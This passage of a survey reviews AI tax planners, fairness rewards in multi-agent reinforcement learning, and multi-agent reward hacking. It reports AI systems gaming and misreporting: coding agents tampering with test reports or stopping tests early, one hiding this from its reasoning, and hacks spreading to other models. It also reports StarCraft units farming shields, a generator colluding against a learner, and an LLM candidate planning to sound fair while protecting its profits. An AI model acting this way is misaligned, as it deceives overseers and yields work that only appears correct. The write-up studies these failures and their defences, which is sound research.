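A planner doesn't have to be trained on a welfare score. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months. Language models also played the households, deciding how much to work and spend. The researchers gave the planner everyone's income and wealth, past tax rates, and past figures for equality and productivity, and asked it to aim for what it considered "best for society". They scored the outcome on equality times productivity but never gave the model that score as a reward.

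By the end of the simulation, the language model had the highest score and the free market the lowest, with the Saez and US taxes in between. Two other language models gave broadly similar results. However, Wang and colleagues define productivity as the households' average wealth and mention no adjustment for prices. Inflation under the language model was about 8%, and at 8% a year, prices more than double in ten years. If everyone's wealth doubles along with prices, equality stays the same and the score doubles, though nobody can buy anything more. The Saez tax had the lowest inflation of the four, so this measure may have put it at a disadvantage. A planner trained on this score could learn to raise it by causing inflation.

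### Simulated citizens who elect the planner

The taxpayers in these systems have no say in who taxes them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) added elections to a simulation in which an eight-billion-parameter language model plays both the planner and the workers, usually 100 of them. Each worker has a *persona*, a short biography that includes political attitudes. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The workers' skills follow US census data on income. The model picks working hours or new tax rates using the results of earlier choices, which are recorded in its prompt, and its weights never change.

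One version makes simulated approval part of the planner's objective. The language model judges whether each persona would be satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. For example, the model judged an entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 to be satisfied because the schedule let the entrepreneur keep 68 cents of the next dollar earned.

The planner tries to maximise the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax. This resembles the weighted utility of Zheng and colleagues, who scale their weights to add up to one. Karten and colleagues give no such scaling, and their formula as written can reward the planner for making a worker worse off. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and has a utility of 8,000, which adds 0.2 to the score. If the worker cuts back to earning $10,000 but receives a share of other people's taxes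 and has a utility of 5,000, the contribution rises to 0.5. Incomes before tax stayed stable in their simulation, so the planner doesn't seem to have exploited this loophole, but its existence makes percentage gains in welfare hard to interpret.

The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim of an improvement on the Saez tax. With the seven US brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over actual US rates, while a schedule from a search modelled on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. In both cases, the search had some advantage because it started from the language model's schedule.

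In the runs with elections, the workers read the candidates' platforms and choose a planner by majority vote every tax year. Karten and colleagues print one candidate's reasoning about its platform. To win votes, the candidate plans to cut rates for middle incomes, which it expects founders to vote for and teachers not to mind. It notes that the plan protects its own profits "while sounding fair to the median voter".

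In one of the two runs Karten and colleagues describe, two of the three workers repeatedly elected each other, much as Ben and Cem could outvote Ana. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. All workers face the same tax schedule, so a majority can only target a minority whose income differs from its own. Karten and colleagues don't compare this run with one that has the same three workers but no elections, so some of the gap may come from differences in skill or from the penalty for dissatisfaction.

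In the other run, with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Each new planner reset the tax rates, and welfare jumped under good schedules and drifted under poor ones. Karten and colleagues write that such elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax because they keep introducing new policies. They also claim in their introduction that turnover stabilises the economy in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a run in which planners rarely lasted a second year.

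### What personas can show about people

Simulations like these can show that a set of rules is exploitable. Nobody instructed the two workers to form a majority against the third, and a designer who sees this happen has good reason to examine the voting rule before using it on people.

They are much weaker evidence of how often people would behave this way. The language model itself wrote the personas from population statistics, and their attitudes to tax are part of the text, so when the entrepreneur objects to high rates, the model is following its instructions. The prompts also steer the choice of working hours. In one example, working less has lowered the worker's utility, and the stated conclusion is that the worker should work more. The workers' responses to tax therefore depend heavily on the utility formula and on such hints.

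Karten and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They matched each demographic trait to the population separately, so combinations of traits, such as age with occupation, are only approximate. Workers' skills never change, and workers adjust their hours within the year. The voters are all copies of one model, so they may share habits that a real electorate doesn't have. When they replaced that model with a stronger one, GPT-4o, the simulation reached 98% of the highest possible welfare instead of 90%, so at least some results depend on the choice of model.

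They report no comparison with human voters or taxpayers. Even the simulated players in the Democratic AI study, which imitated real ones, mispredicted the vote in the most unequal groups. Personas not fitted to people's choices could be less accurate still, and only an experiment with people would show by how much.

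## Learning agents rewarded for disliking inequality

The taxpayers in *The AI Economist* were rewarded only for their own coins, minus their labour, so they avoided tax whenever that increased their reward. A designer can instead add a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward and do without a planner. Agents trained this way have cooperated in games where selfish agents failed. But the formula behind most of this work can also reward an agent for harming others, or let selfish agents exploit it.

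### A formula for envy and guilt

The formula comes from economics. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people sometimes give up money to make an outcome more equal. They proposed that player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the player's own payoff, and each sum runs over the other n − 1 players. The first sum measures how far others are ahead of the player, and the second how far they are behind, so α represents envy and β represents guilt. (This α is unrelated to the one in the alpha-fair family.) Players compare others' payoffs only with their own, so inequality between two other people doesn't matter to them.

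With two players, a guilt weight β of 0.5 makes the one who is ahead indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At a weight of 1, that player would throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and kept β below 1. They also assumed that β is never larger than α, the weight on being behind, but set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will pay a dollar to cut the other's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars, or 1.25 when α is 4.

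Fehr and Schmidt chose weights to match the offers people make and reject in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They assumed an envy weight of 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%. A responder with an envy weight of 4 rejects any share below 4/9 of the sum. For guilt, they assumed a weight of 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%.

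### Smoothed rewards

The formula needs one payoff per player, but learning agents receive rewards at many different steps. If Ana eats an apple at one step and Ben eats one at the next, comparing each step on its own shows inequality twice, although they end up equal. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore had agents compare running totals that fade over time:

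eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t)

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

N is the number of agents, r is the reward from the game, γ is the discount factor, and λ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. The agent learns to maximise u. Hughes and colleagues print the guilt term with mixed-up subscripts, so this version follows Fehr and Schmidt's. The method requires every agent to see everyone's smoothed reward.

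After trying a range of weights, the team got its strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. The guilt weight isn't comparable to the much larger human estimates, because a smoothed reward counts again at every step until it fades. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would add 1 to the smoothed reward, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. An agent that stayed ahead of everyone would then lose about 0.5 to guilt for an apple worth 1. If γλ were 0.96, the total would be 25 and the guilt 1.25, so the agent would do better to leave the apple, even if nobody else got it.

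### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In both, an apple gives a reward of 1, and agents can fine each other. A fine takes 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from the agent that receives it.

- In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only if somebody removes waste from a separate body of water. Each agent earns more by staying in the field, but if they all do, there are no apples.
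- In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. With three or more close by, an apple reappears with a probability of 5% per step. With one, the probability is 0.5%, and with none it is zero. Agents that pick as fast as they can destroy the orchard.

Selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt helped in both, though mainly in Cleanup, while envy helped only in Harvest:

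| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, but most of the group must have the guilt term | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents have it | Much larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its lead is to remove waste, because that lets apples grow for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly did most of the cleaning. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine others, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, and a single envious agent could enforce this by fining agents that picked too many.

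Hughes and colleagues argue that the envy and guilt terms both work as an early warning. Overpicking creates inequality at once, but the damage appears much later. When they delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared.

Enforcement in Harvest used up a large part of what the agents gained from a healthy orchard, since each fine reduced the group's reward by as much as losing 51 apples.

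### Envy rewards harm

Suppose one agent has a reward of 2 and another has 8. With the envy weight of 5, the first agent's utility is 2 − 5 × 6 = −28. If it can cut the other agent's reward to 3, its utility rises to 2 − 5 × 1 = −3. This is an example of levelling down, because the envious agent gains 25 in utility although its own reward is unchanged and the other agent has lost 5.

The fine in Hughes and colleagues' games makes it even easier. It would reduce the first agent's reward to 1 and the second's to −42, which gives the first agent a utility of 1 − 0.05 × 43 = −1.15. The guilt term barely discourages it from overdoing the punishment. (The example treats the rewards as single payoffs, without smoothing.)

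The team's agents did this kind of harm in a test called *Take apples*. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent had a button that removed all the remaining apples from the richer one's room. Pressing it gained the poorer agent nothing, so selfish agents had no reason to do it, but envious agents did. People who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game also give up money to deny the other player more, so the formula copies real human behavior, though a designer who wants fair agents may not want to copy it.

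The same behaviour was useful in Harvest because the agents with the most apples were usually the ones destroying the orchard. The formula doesn't include how an agent got ahead, so an envious agent has as much reason to fine one that is simply faster as one that is destroying the orchard.

### How a selfish agent lives off guilty ones

Guilt has a different weakness. Suppose two agents share a field like the one in Cleanup, and each can either help with the cleaning or only pick apples. An agent's reward depends on what both do:

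| | The other agent cleans | The other agent only picks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 |
| Only pick | 8 | 0 |

An agent with a guilt weight of 0.4 and no envy cleans whatever the other agent does. If the other agent cleans, the guilty agent gets 6 by cleaning too and 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6 by picking. If the other agent only picks, the guilty agent gets 2 by cleaning and nothing by picking. A selfish partner can learn this and only pick, which leaves the selfish agent with 8 and the guilty one with 2.

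*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes the payoff of an exploiter with guilt as a weighted average of the two agents' payoffs, here 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2. Guilt can thus stop an agent from exploiting others, but it has no effect when the agent is being exploited. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that cooperation required a whole population of them.

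A moderate amount of envy would protect the guilty agent. With an envy weight of 0.5, cleaning alone is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the agent stops cleaning. A selfish partner then has a reason to help, because it earns 6 by helping and 0 by picking. Until the partner learns to help, neither agent gets any apples.

In larger groups, envy can also stop players with strong guilt from contributing. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which four players decide how much to put into a common fund, and each coin contributed pays every player 0.4 coins. A player with a guilt weight below 0.6 contributes nothing. If everyone's envy weight is at least as large as their guilt weight, one such player is enough to make contributing irrational for the other three, however strong their guilt, because their envy of the free rider outweighs it. This is consistent with the experiments they collected on such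 games, in which 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round.

The result changes if players can pay to punish each other. One player with enough guilt and envy can then keep everyone contributing, provided punishing costs little. For an envy weight of 4 in a group of four, taking a coin from someone must cost the punisher less than about 0.27 coins. In an experiment where people could punish each other, roughly 80% contributed everything in the final round. Fines in Harvest cost only 0.02 per point taken, which may help explain why one envious agent was enough there, though the games differ in other ways.

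### Later versions of the idea

Researchers still use the formula, often as a baseline for newer methods. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also reports that an aversion to being ahead leads agents to share work such as cleaning. The original method required agents to observe others' rewards, and this paper is about getting cooperation without that.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups whose members differ in how they weigh their own rewards against others'. In two games, agents from these mixed groups learned policies that performed better and worked in a wider range of situations than those learned in uniform groups. This suggests that giving every agent the same fairness term may not be the best choice, even apart from the risk of exploitation.

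*Fairness over Equality* (2026) concerns games in which the agents are in unequal positions. In these games, the Fehr-Schmidt formula treats every difference in reward as unfair, including differences that arise because an agent has more to do or a better starting position.

### The Fair-Efficient Network

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a reward that takes account of the group's average as well as the gap. Their method, the Fair-Efficient Network, gives agent i the reward

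(ū/c) × 1 / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the group's average, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and ε is a small number (0.1 in their experiments) that prevents division by zero. The first factor rises with the group's average. The second falls when the agent moves away from that average in either direction.

The deviation is relative, so halving everyone's rewards leaves the second factor unchanged and halves the first. A group therefore can't raise its score by shrinking everything in proportion, as it could with a penalty on the absolute gap. But the reward doesn't prevent levelling down. With c = 10, two agents score as follows:

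| Average rewards | Score for each agent |
|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.00 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.00 |

Cutting the richer agent from 8 to 2 almost triples both agents' scores, so even the richer one has a reason to give up its apples. Sharing them would be better still, and Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies use all the resources and divide them equally. But their proof assumes that agents can share in any proportion over unlimited time. If the richer agent's six extra units can't go to anyone else, destroying them earns both agents a higher reward.

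It is also hard for a single policy to learn when to take a resource and when to hold back. Jiang and Lu therefore gave each agent a controller that switches between four sub-policies. One maximises the agent's own reward, and the other three learn varied behaviour, such as staying away from the resource. The controller tends to choose the selfish sub-policy when the agent is below average and one of the others when it is above.

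In their first test, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time:

| Method | Resource in use | Share of the worst-off agent | Share of the best-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 4% | 35% |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 90% | 18% | 28% |
| Same reward, single policy | 57% | 10% | 18% |

(Each share is the fraction of steps in which the agent had the resource, averaged over five runs.)

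With the single policy, the agents got fairly equal shares but wasted much of the resource. The best-off agent got no more than the worst-off agent did under the full method. The good result therefore depended on the controller as well as the reward formula.

The comparison with inequity aversion is less convincing than it looks. Jiang and Lu used the weights of 5 and 0.05 but, according to their formula, compared rewards at each step without smoothing. Only one agent can hold the resource at a time, so even perfect turn-taking looks unequal at every step. A waiting agent loses 5/3 of a point each time another agent uses the resource, and would score better if nobody used it. The test also lacked the fines that made envy useful in Harvest.

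In a second test, ten agents chased targets and became larger and faster with each one they caught. Selfish agents caught 791 in total, but the worst-off agent caught only one and the best-off caught 202. Agents using the Fair-Efficient Network caught 830, with between 79 and 94 each. The totals are too close to show that fairness raised output, but it clearly didn't reduce it. In a third test, a product needed one part from each of five agents. Agents using the method made 48 products, against 19 for selfish agents and 19 for inequity-averse ones. Output in this test depends on the agent that makes the fewest parts, so the task itself almost required equality.

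*AdaFair-MARL* (2025) replaces the fixed fairness weight with a limit on how unevenly the agents' work is divided. The training algorithm adjusts the penalty according to how well the agents meet the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess a weight. The designer still chooses what to equalise, and agents can meet the limit by all doing less work unless their other rewards discourage it.

### An arbitrator for selfish agents

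Some recent methods leave the agents selfish and give a central program a limited role. In Kumar and Yeoh's *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025), each agent first learns to estimate the long-term return from every action open to it. It sends these estimates to an arbitrator, which decides who gets which resource. The arbitrator adds two adjustments to each estimate and then picks the allocation with the highest total:

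- The *fairness gain* is how much a chosen fairness measure would change if only this agent received its estimated return.
- The *advantage correction* compares this gain with the average gain from giving the same resource to another agent. It lowers the bids of agents that are already well off.

The method needs no further training. Kumar and Yeoh prove that raising the fairness weight never lowers the sum of the individual fairness gains in a single decision. This is a stronger guarantee than La Malfa and colleagues had for their penalties, but it doesn't ensure a fairer result over a whole episode.

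One test shows why the correction is necessary. Four agents compete for a single job over 100 steps, and an agent that hands it over earns nothing in that step. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. Taking frequent turns splits a total of 50 equally, while the best fair schedule gives each agent 24, for a total of 96. Under the two welfare functions tested, keeping the job always counts as a fairness gain because it raises somebody's return, so without the correction the first agent never gives it up. With the correction, a search over two weights found schedules close to the best fair schedule.

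In a simulation of 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan, the method balanced fairness to drivers with the number of passengers served better than an earlier method designed for taxis. A variant of the earlier method that kept only the positive fairness adjustments eventually made drivers' trip numbers more unequal than using no adjustment.

Kumar and Yeoh also used data on households at risk of homelessness, where the arbitrator chose one of four kinds of help for each household. They grouped the households separately by each of 38 features, such as race or family size. For 90% of the features, the method cut the Gini coefficient of the groups' risk of becoming homeless again by 60%. They also tracked the overall risk, which matters because an arbitrator could lower the coefficient by raising the risk for safer groups.

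The arbitrator relies on the agents' estimates, and the proofs assume that these are correct. Agents with different owners might learn to exaggerate how much a resource is worth to them. Kumar and Yeoh don't test this.

### Mediators that choose the leader

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives its central program, the mediator, even less power. In its games, one agent leads at each step and the others respond predictably. The mediator mainly chooses the leader, and learns to maximise the return of the worst-off agent.

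In one game, a leader that goes straight gets 7 and its follower gets 2, while a leader that brakes gives both of them 6. Over four steps, two selfish agents that take turns leading and always go straight earn 18 each, but they could earn 24 each by braking. Their returns are equal because they take turns, even though neither leads fairly.

The mediator changes this by using a record of what each agent has earned. It can let agents that led fairly lead again, and since leading is usually an advantage, selfish agents learn to brake. That incentive disappears at the last step, when there is no future lead to lose, so the mediator can threaten to transfer reward from one agent to another at the end. A leader that goes straight at the last step could lose up to 5 points, leaving it with 2 instead of the 6 it gets by braking.

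Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared the full mediator with two weaker versions, a fixed leader, alternating leaders and an elected leader, in games with two and four agents. The full mediator reached the fairest possible result in the braking game and came close in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, a leader could collect a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to its follower, or one worth 4 to each. When every agent had a selfish option of this kind, only the full mediator reliably led them to choose the fair resource. Elections gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader.

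None of the agents has a guilt term, so a selfish agent can't exploit guilty ones. The method depends instead on leading bringing more reward than following. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi leave open what happens when following brings more reward, and when followers plan ahead instead of responding only to the current step.

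## Groups of agents that exploited a faulty reward

Developers often give every agent in a team the same reward, such as the number of goals the team scores. No agent can then gain at a teammate's expense, the way selfish agents gained from guilty ones. But a shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed, so it is a poor guide to what each one should change.

### Lazy agents

An agent that can't see its teammates has trouble telling their results from its own. Suppose two robots deliver parcels, and each receives the team's total as its reward. Robot B is still learning, so it delivers ten parcels on half its shifts and none on the rest. Robot A can work, which adds one parcel, or stand still. If A tries each option for one shift, standing still will bring the higher reward a quarter of the time, when B has a good shift while A is idle and a bad one while A is working.

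A would have to try each option about 200 times before the one-parcel difference was twice the typical error from B's luck. If A's reward counted only A's own deliveries, one try of each would be enough. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls signals that come from a teammate's unseen behaviour *spurious rewards*.

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team in which one player has become the better scorer. If that player scores from half of its shots and the other from a tenth, the team loses 0.4 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to its teammate. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting, and misses the practice that might have made it the better of the two.

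This is a *lazy agent*. It receives the same reward as its teammate without contributing, but it stays idle because its attempts to learn lower the team's reward, not because it is rewarded anyway. In the experiments, this happened when a single program controlled both agents. The reward trained the agents poorly, but it accurately counted the goals the designer wanted, so laziness isn't reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

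### Dividing the credit

Rewarding each player for its own goals would make the weaker one practise, but also shoot when it should pass. *Difference rewards* instead give an agent the team's result minus an estimate of what the result would have been without the agent's action. Robot A would then get 1 for working and 0 for standing still, whatever B did. This removes the noise but not the laziness, since the weaker footballer would still get −0.4 for an average shot. Making the estimate also requires knowledge of the whole system, which Sunehag and colleagues consider often impractical.

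Their own method, *value decomposition*, learns how to divide the credit. Each agent has a network that assigns a value to every action it could take, based only on what that agent has seen and done. Training adjusts the networks so that their sum predicts the team's future reward:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(what agent 1 has seen, its action) + Q₂(what agent 2 has seen, its action)

Agent 1's network can't predict rewards that depend only on things agent 2 has seen, so agent 2's network tends to learn to predict them. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and together these choices maximise the sum of the networks' values.

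The researchers tested value decomposition on seven tasks for two agents. In one, a team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. The agents received no information about whose delivery had earned the points, but each agent's values rose mostly before its own deliveries. Across the tasks, value decomposition clearly outperformed both a single program controlling both agents and separate agents that learned directly from the team reward.

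It didn't always prevent laziness. When the two agents had to fetch objects through a single narrow corridor, one still became lazy unless they shared a network, so that whatever one learned the other learned too. But sharing a network caused problems in a task where one agent's apples were worth ten times as much as the other's.

A plain sum also can't represent an action that is useful only if a teammate does something specific at the same time. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists two later methods, QMIX and QTRAN, that also learn to split the team's value. QMIX allows combinations more complex than a sum. Both methods still assume that the agents' individual best choices together form the best choice for the team.

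These values are a poor basis for deciding what each agent deserves, because the split between agents is partly arbitrary. If you add 10 to all of one agent's values and subtract 10 from all of the other's, the total and both agents' choices stay the same.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues separate two sources of reward hacking. Sometimes the reward is flawed, so an agent can score well without doing what the designer wanted, as with the envy term that rewarded agents for harming others. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets an agent skip the challenge. Designers usually fix the first problem by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment, though the boundary between them isn't sharp.

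In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark, each unit of a small army is a separate learning agent. The designers wanted the units to coordinate and win battles, and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for the shields to recover and attack again.

Suppose an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it outright earns 100, while stripping its shield ten times earns 500 and leaves it alive. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched the exploit but don't say how. One solution would be to subtract points whenever a shield grows back, so repeated attacks on it would earn nothing extra.

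The other exploit appeared in experiments without the damage reward. The agents' scores rose, and the researchers thought their training was working until they looked at what the agents were doing. The units had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle. The score correctly measured how well the army did, but the learning agents hadn't done the fighting. The researchers changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

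### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tested whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. They put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare, and neither team received rewards during that time. At each step after that, hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

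The agents' strategies developed in stages:

1. Seekers learned to chase and hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. Ten million games later, hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter.
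6. Hiders learned to lock every box before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride a box, which the researchers call box surfing, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore move it by holding on to it.

The seekers would have gained nothing from box surfing if the hiders had left the ramps near their shelter. Like the taxpayers who timed their income to suit the planner's brackets, the seekers found an exploit that worked because of how others behaved. A designer who tests a single agent, or a group early in training, may therefore miss exploits that only become useful later.

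Hiders found exploits too. In early versions the play area had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues describe how hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, using it as a screen. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the area. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and disappear, so seekers couldn't use it.

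The reward alone could not have shown any of this, because one team's reward is always the negative of the other's, so the scores may look flat while both teams are changing. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Even these figures need interpretation. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock them all.

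The reward scored what the designers intended, hiding and being seen, so the flaw was in the environment. Removing every such flaw in advance is difficult, and Baker and colleagues leave it to future research. The hiders learned their defence against box surfing through training, without any repair to the environment, and it protected only their own reward.

### Collusion against a learner

Agents can also exploit a reward together. The training method PAIRED uses three programs: a generator that designs tasks, a learner that the researchers want to improve, and a rival. The generator and the rival both receive the rival's score minus the learner's as their reward. This is meant to produce tasks that the learner can't yet do but that the rival has shown to be possible.

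Researchers tried this with a simulated robot whose joints the generator could make stiffer or looser during an attempt. Training failed. The generator appeared to distinguish between the agents, and it made the task much harder for the learner and easier for the rival. If the rival scores 60 points and the learner 50 on a fair task, the gap is 10. If the generator helps the rival and obstructs the learner, the scores might be 90 and 5, a gap of 85, and the learner learns nothing.

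Dharna and colleagues never fully established how the generator told the two agents apart. They suggest that the agents had begun to move differently, so the robot's position revealed which agent was controlling it, and that the rival may have learned to return to positions the generator would recognise. They don't mention a solution. Fixing the joint settings before either agent starts would prevent this kind of favouritism, but the generator could then no longer react during an attempt.

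### Reward hacks that spread between coding agents

In the StarCraft, hide-and-seek and PAIRED cases, agents found their exploits by trial and error. Language models can also learn an exploit by reading another agent's work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta with agents that write programs for contest problems. The researchers wanted correct programs, but they rewarded the agents for passing an automated test. The test loaded any extra files submitted with a program, so a submission could interfere with its own grading.

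The researchers first created two *source* agents from small open-weight models. They trained the models on about 47,000 artificial documents that described the test's weaknesses and called exploiting them misaligned. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on the contest problems. Both models learned to cheat. One mostly tampered with how the test reported its results. The other mostly stopped the test early, and it hid its cheating from its written reasoning in every confirmed case.

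To count as a hack, a program had to contain a known trick, pass the weak test and fail a stricter test that the trick couldn't fool. Other models, which had no such training, then worked alongside the sources in three ways:

- *Code.* The model saw three, five or ten of a source's passing programs for other problems before writing its own.
- *Shared memory.* The model and a source solved the same problems separately over 12 rounds, and the model could look up everyone's earlier programs and test results.
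- *Plans.* A source wrote a plan in ordinary language, and the model turned it into a program.

With the source that tampered with test reports, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | Code (ten programs) | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
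| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

(The first two columns give the share of submitted programs that were hacks. The last gives the share of problems with at least one hack in up to 16 attempts, with the source revising its plan after each failure, so it isn't directly comparable.)

The models in the table received no training during these tests and had only seen that such programs passed. A low figure can mean that a model refused to cheat or that it didn't understand the trick. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the trick from examples but often cheated when a plan spelled out how, which suggests that it had been unable rather than unwilling. With plans from an ordinary model, no coder cheated on more than about 1% of problems.

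First attempts can also understate how often a model cheats. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first try. But after seeing ten of the source's programs, it cheated in 24.9% of the cases where it failed, saw the error messages and could try again.

The sources were artificial in that the researchers had taught them the test's weaknesses. When the researchers left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning, the hack rate in other models was at most 2.1%. The study therefore shows that a hack can spread once an agent has learned it, but not how often agents learn one in ordinary training.

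### When a hack keeps spreading

Hu and colleagues also removed the source after its first contact and let each new agent learn from the previous agent's programs. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, some hacks survived and a few became more common.

They explain this with a formula that resembles the reproduction number of a disease. Suppose a small fraction x of the programs passed to the next agent are hacks. An agent that sees k programs has a chance of about k × x of seeing one. Let θ be the probability that it then submits a hack of its own, and u the probability that it passes the test when it has seen none. The fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is then about R × x, where

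R = k × θ / u

If an agent sees five programs, copies a hack 10% of the time and otherwise passes 40% of the time, R is 1.25 and hacks become more common. If the agent otherwise passes 80% of the time, R is 0.625 and hacks die out. The formula assumes that θ is constant along the chain, but θ can rise as the hacks become more convincing.

This seems to have happened in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the source that stopped the test early. Later agents placed the trick inside ordinary-looking code and added comments justifying it, which became more frequent and persuasive. Ten programs from the original source led Qwen3-235B to cheat in 15.6% of its submissions, while ten from the sixth agent in the chain led it to cheat in 87.1%.

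Code comments alone have misled a model before. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, to cover every combination of skills. The writer began adding comments that described simple, unrelated code as requiring advanced skills, and the labeller listed those skills. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. Removing comments might also slow the spread of a hack between coding agents, but it wouldn't expose a trick hidden in the code itself.

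### Coordinators and reviewers

An agent that never cheats can still help a hack spread. In another test, an *orchestrator* assigned each problem to one of four coders, one of which was a source. The orchestrator was supposed to get problems solved correctly at low cost, and it could see each coder's past programs, test results, size and cost. Several models in this role chose the source more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, including when they had no information about size or cost. The source's hacks had improved its record. If agents share their programs, assigning more problems to the source gives the others more hacks to copy.

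Combining several coders' work offered better protection, provided an honest coder's program had also passed the test. A model received four programs for the same problem, one of them from a source, and wrote the team's final version. When an honest program had passed, less than 1% of final versions were hacks. When only the source's program had passed, the share reached 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with one source and 34.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other.

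Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of code review on teams that worked from a source's plans. When they asked coders to check whether their own programs really solved the problem, every coder cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes. A separate reviewer that could reject programs worked better. Every model they tried as the reviewer reduced the number of hacks that got through, several to almost none. Most reviewers let more hacks through when told that the program had passed its tests, so withholding that information is safer.

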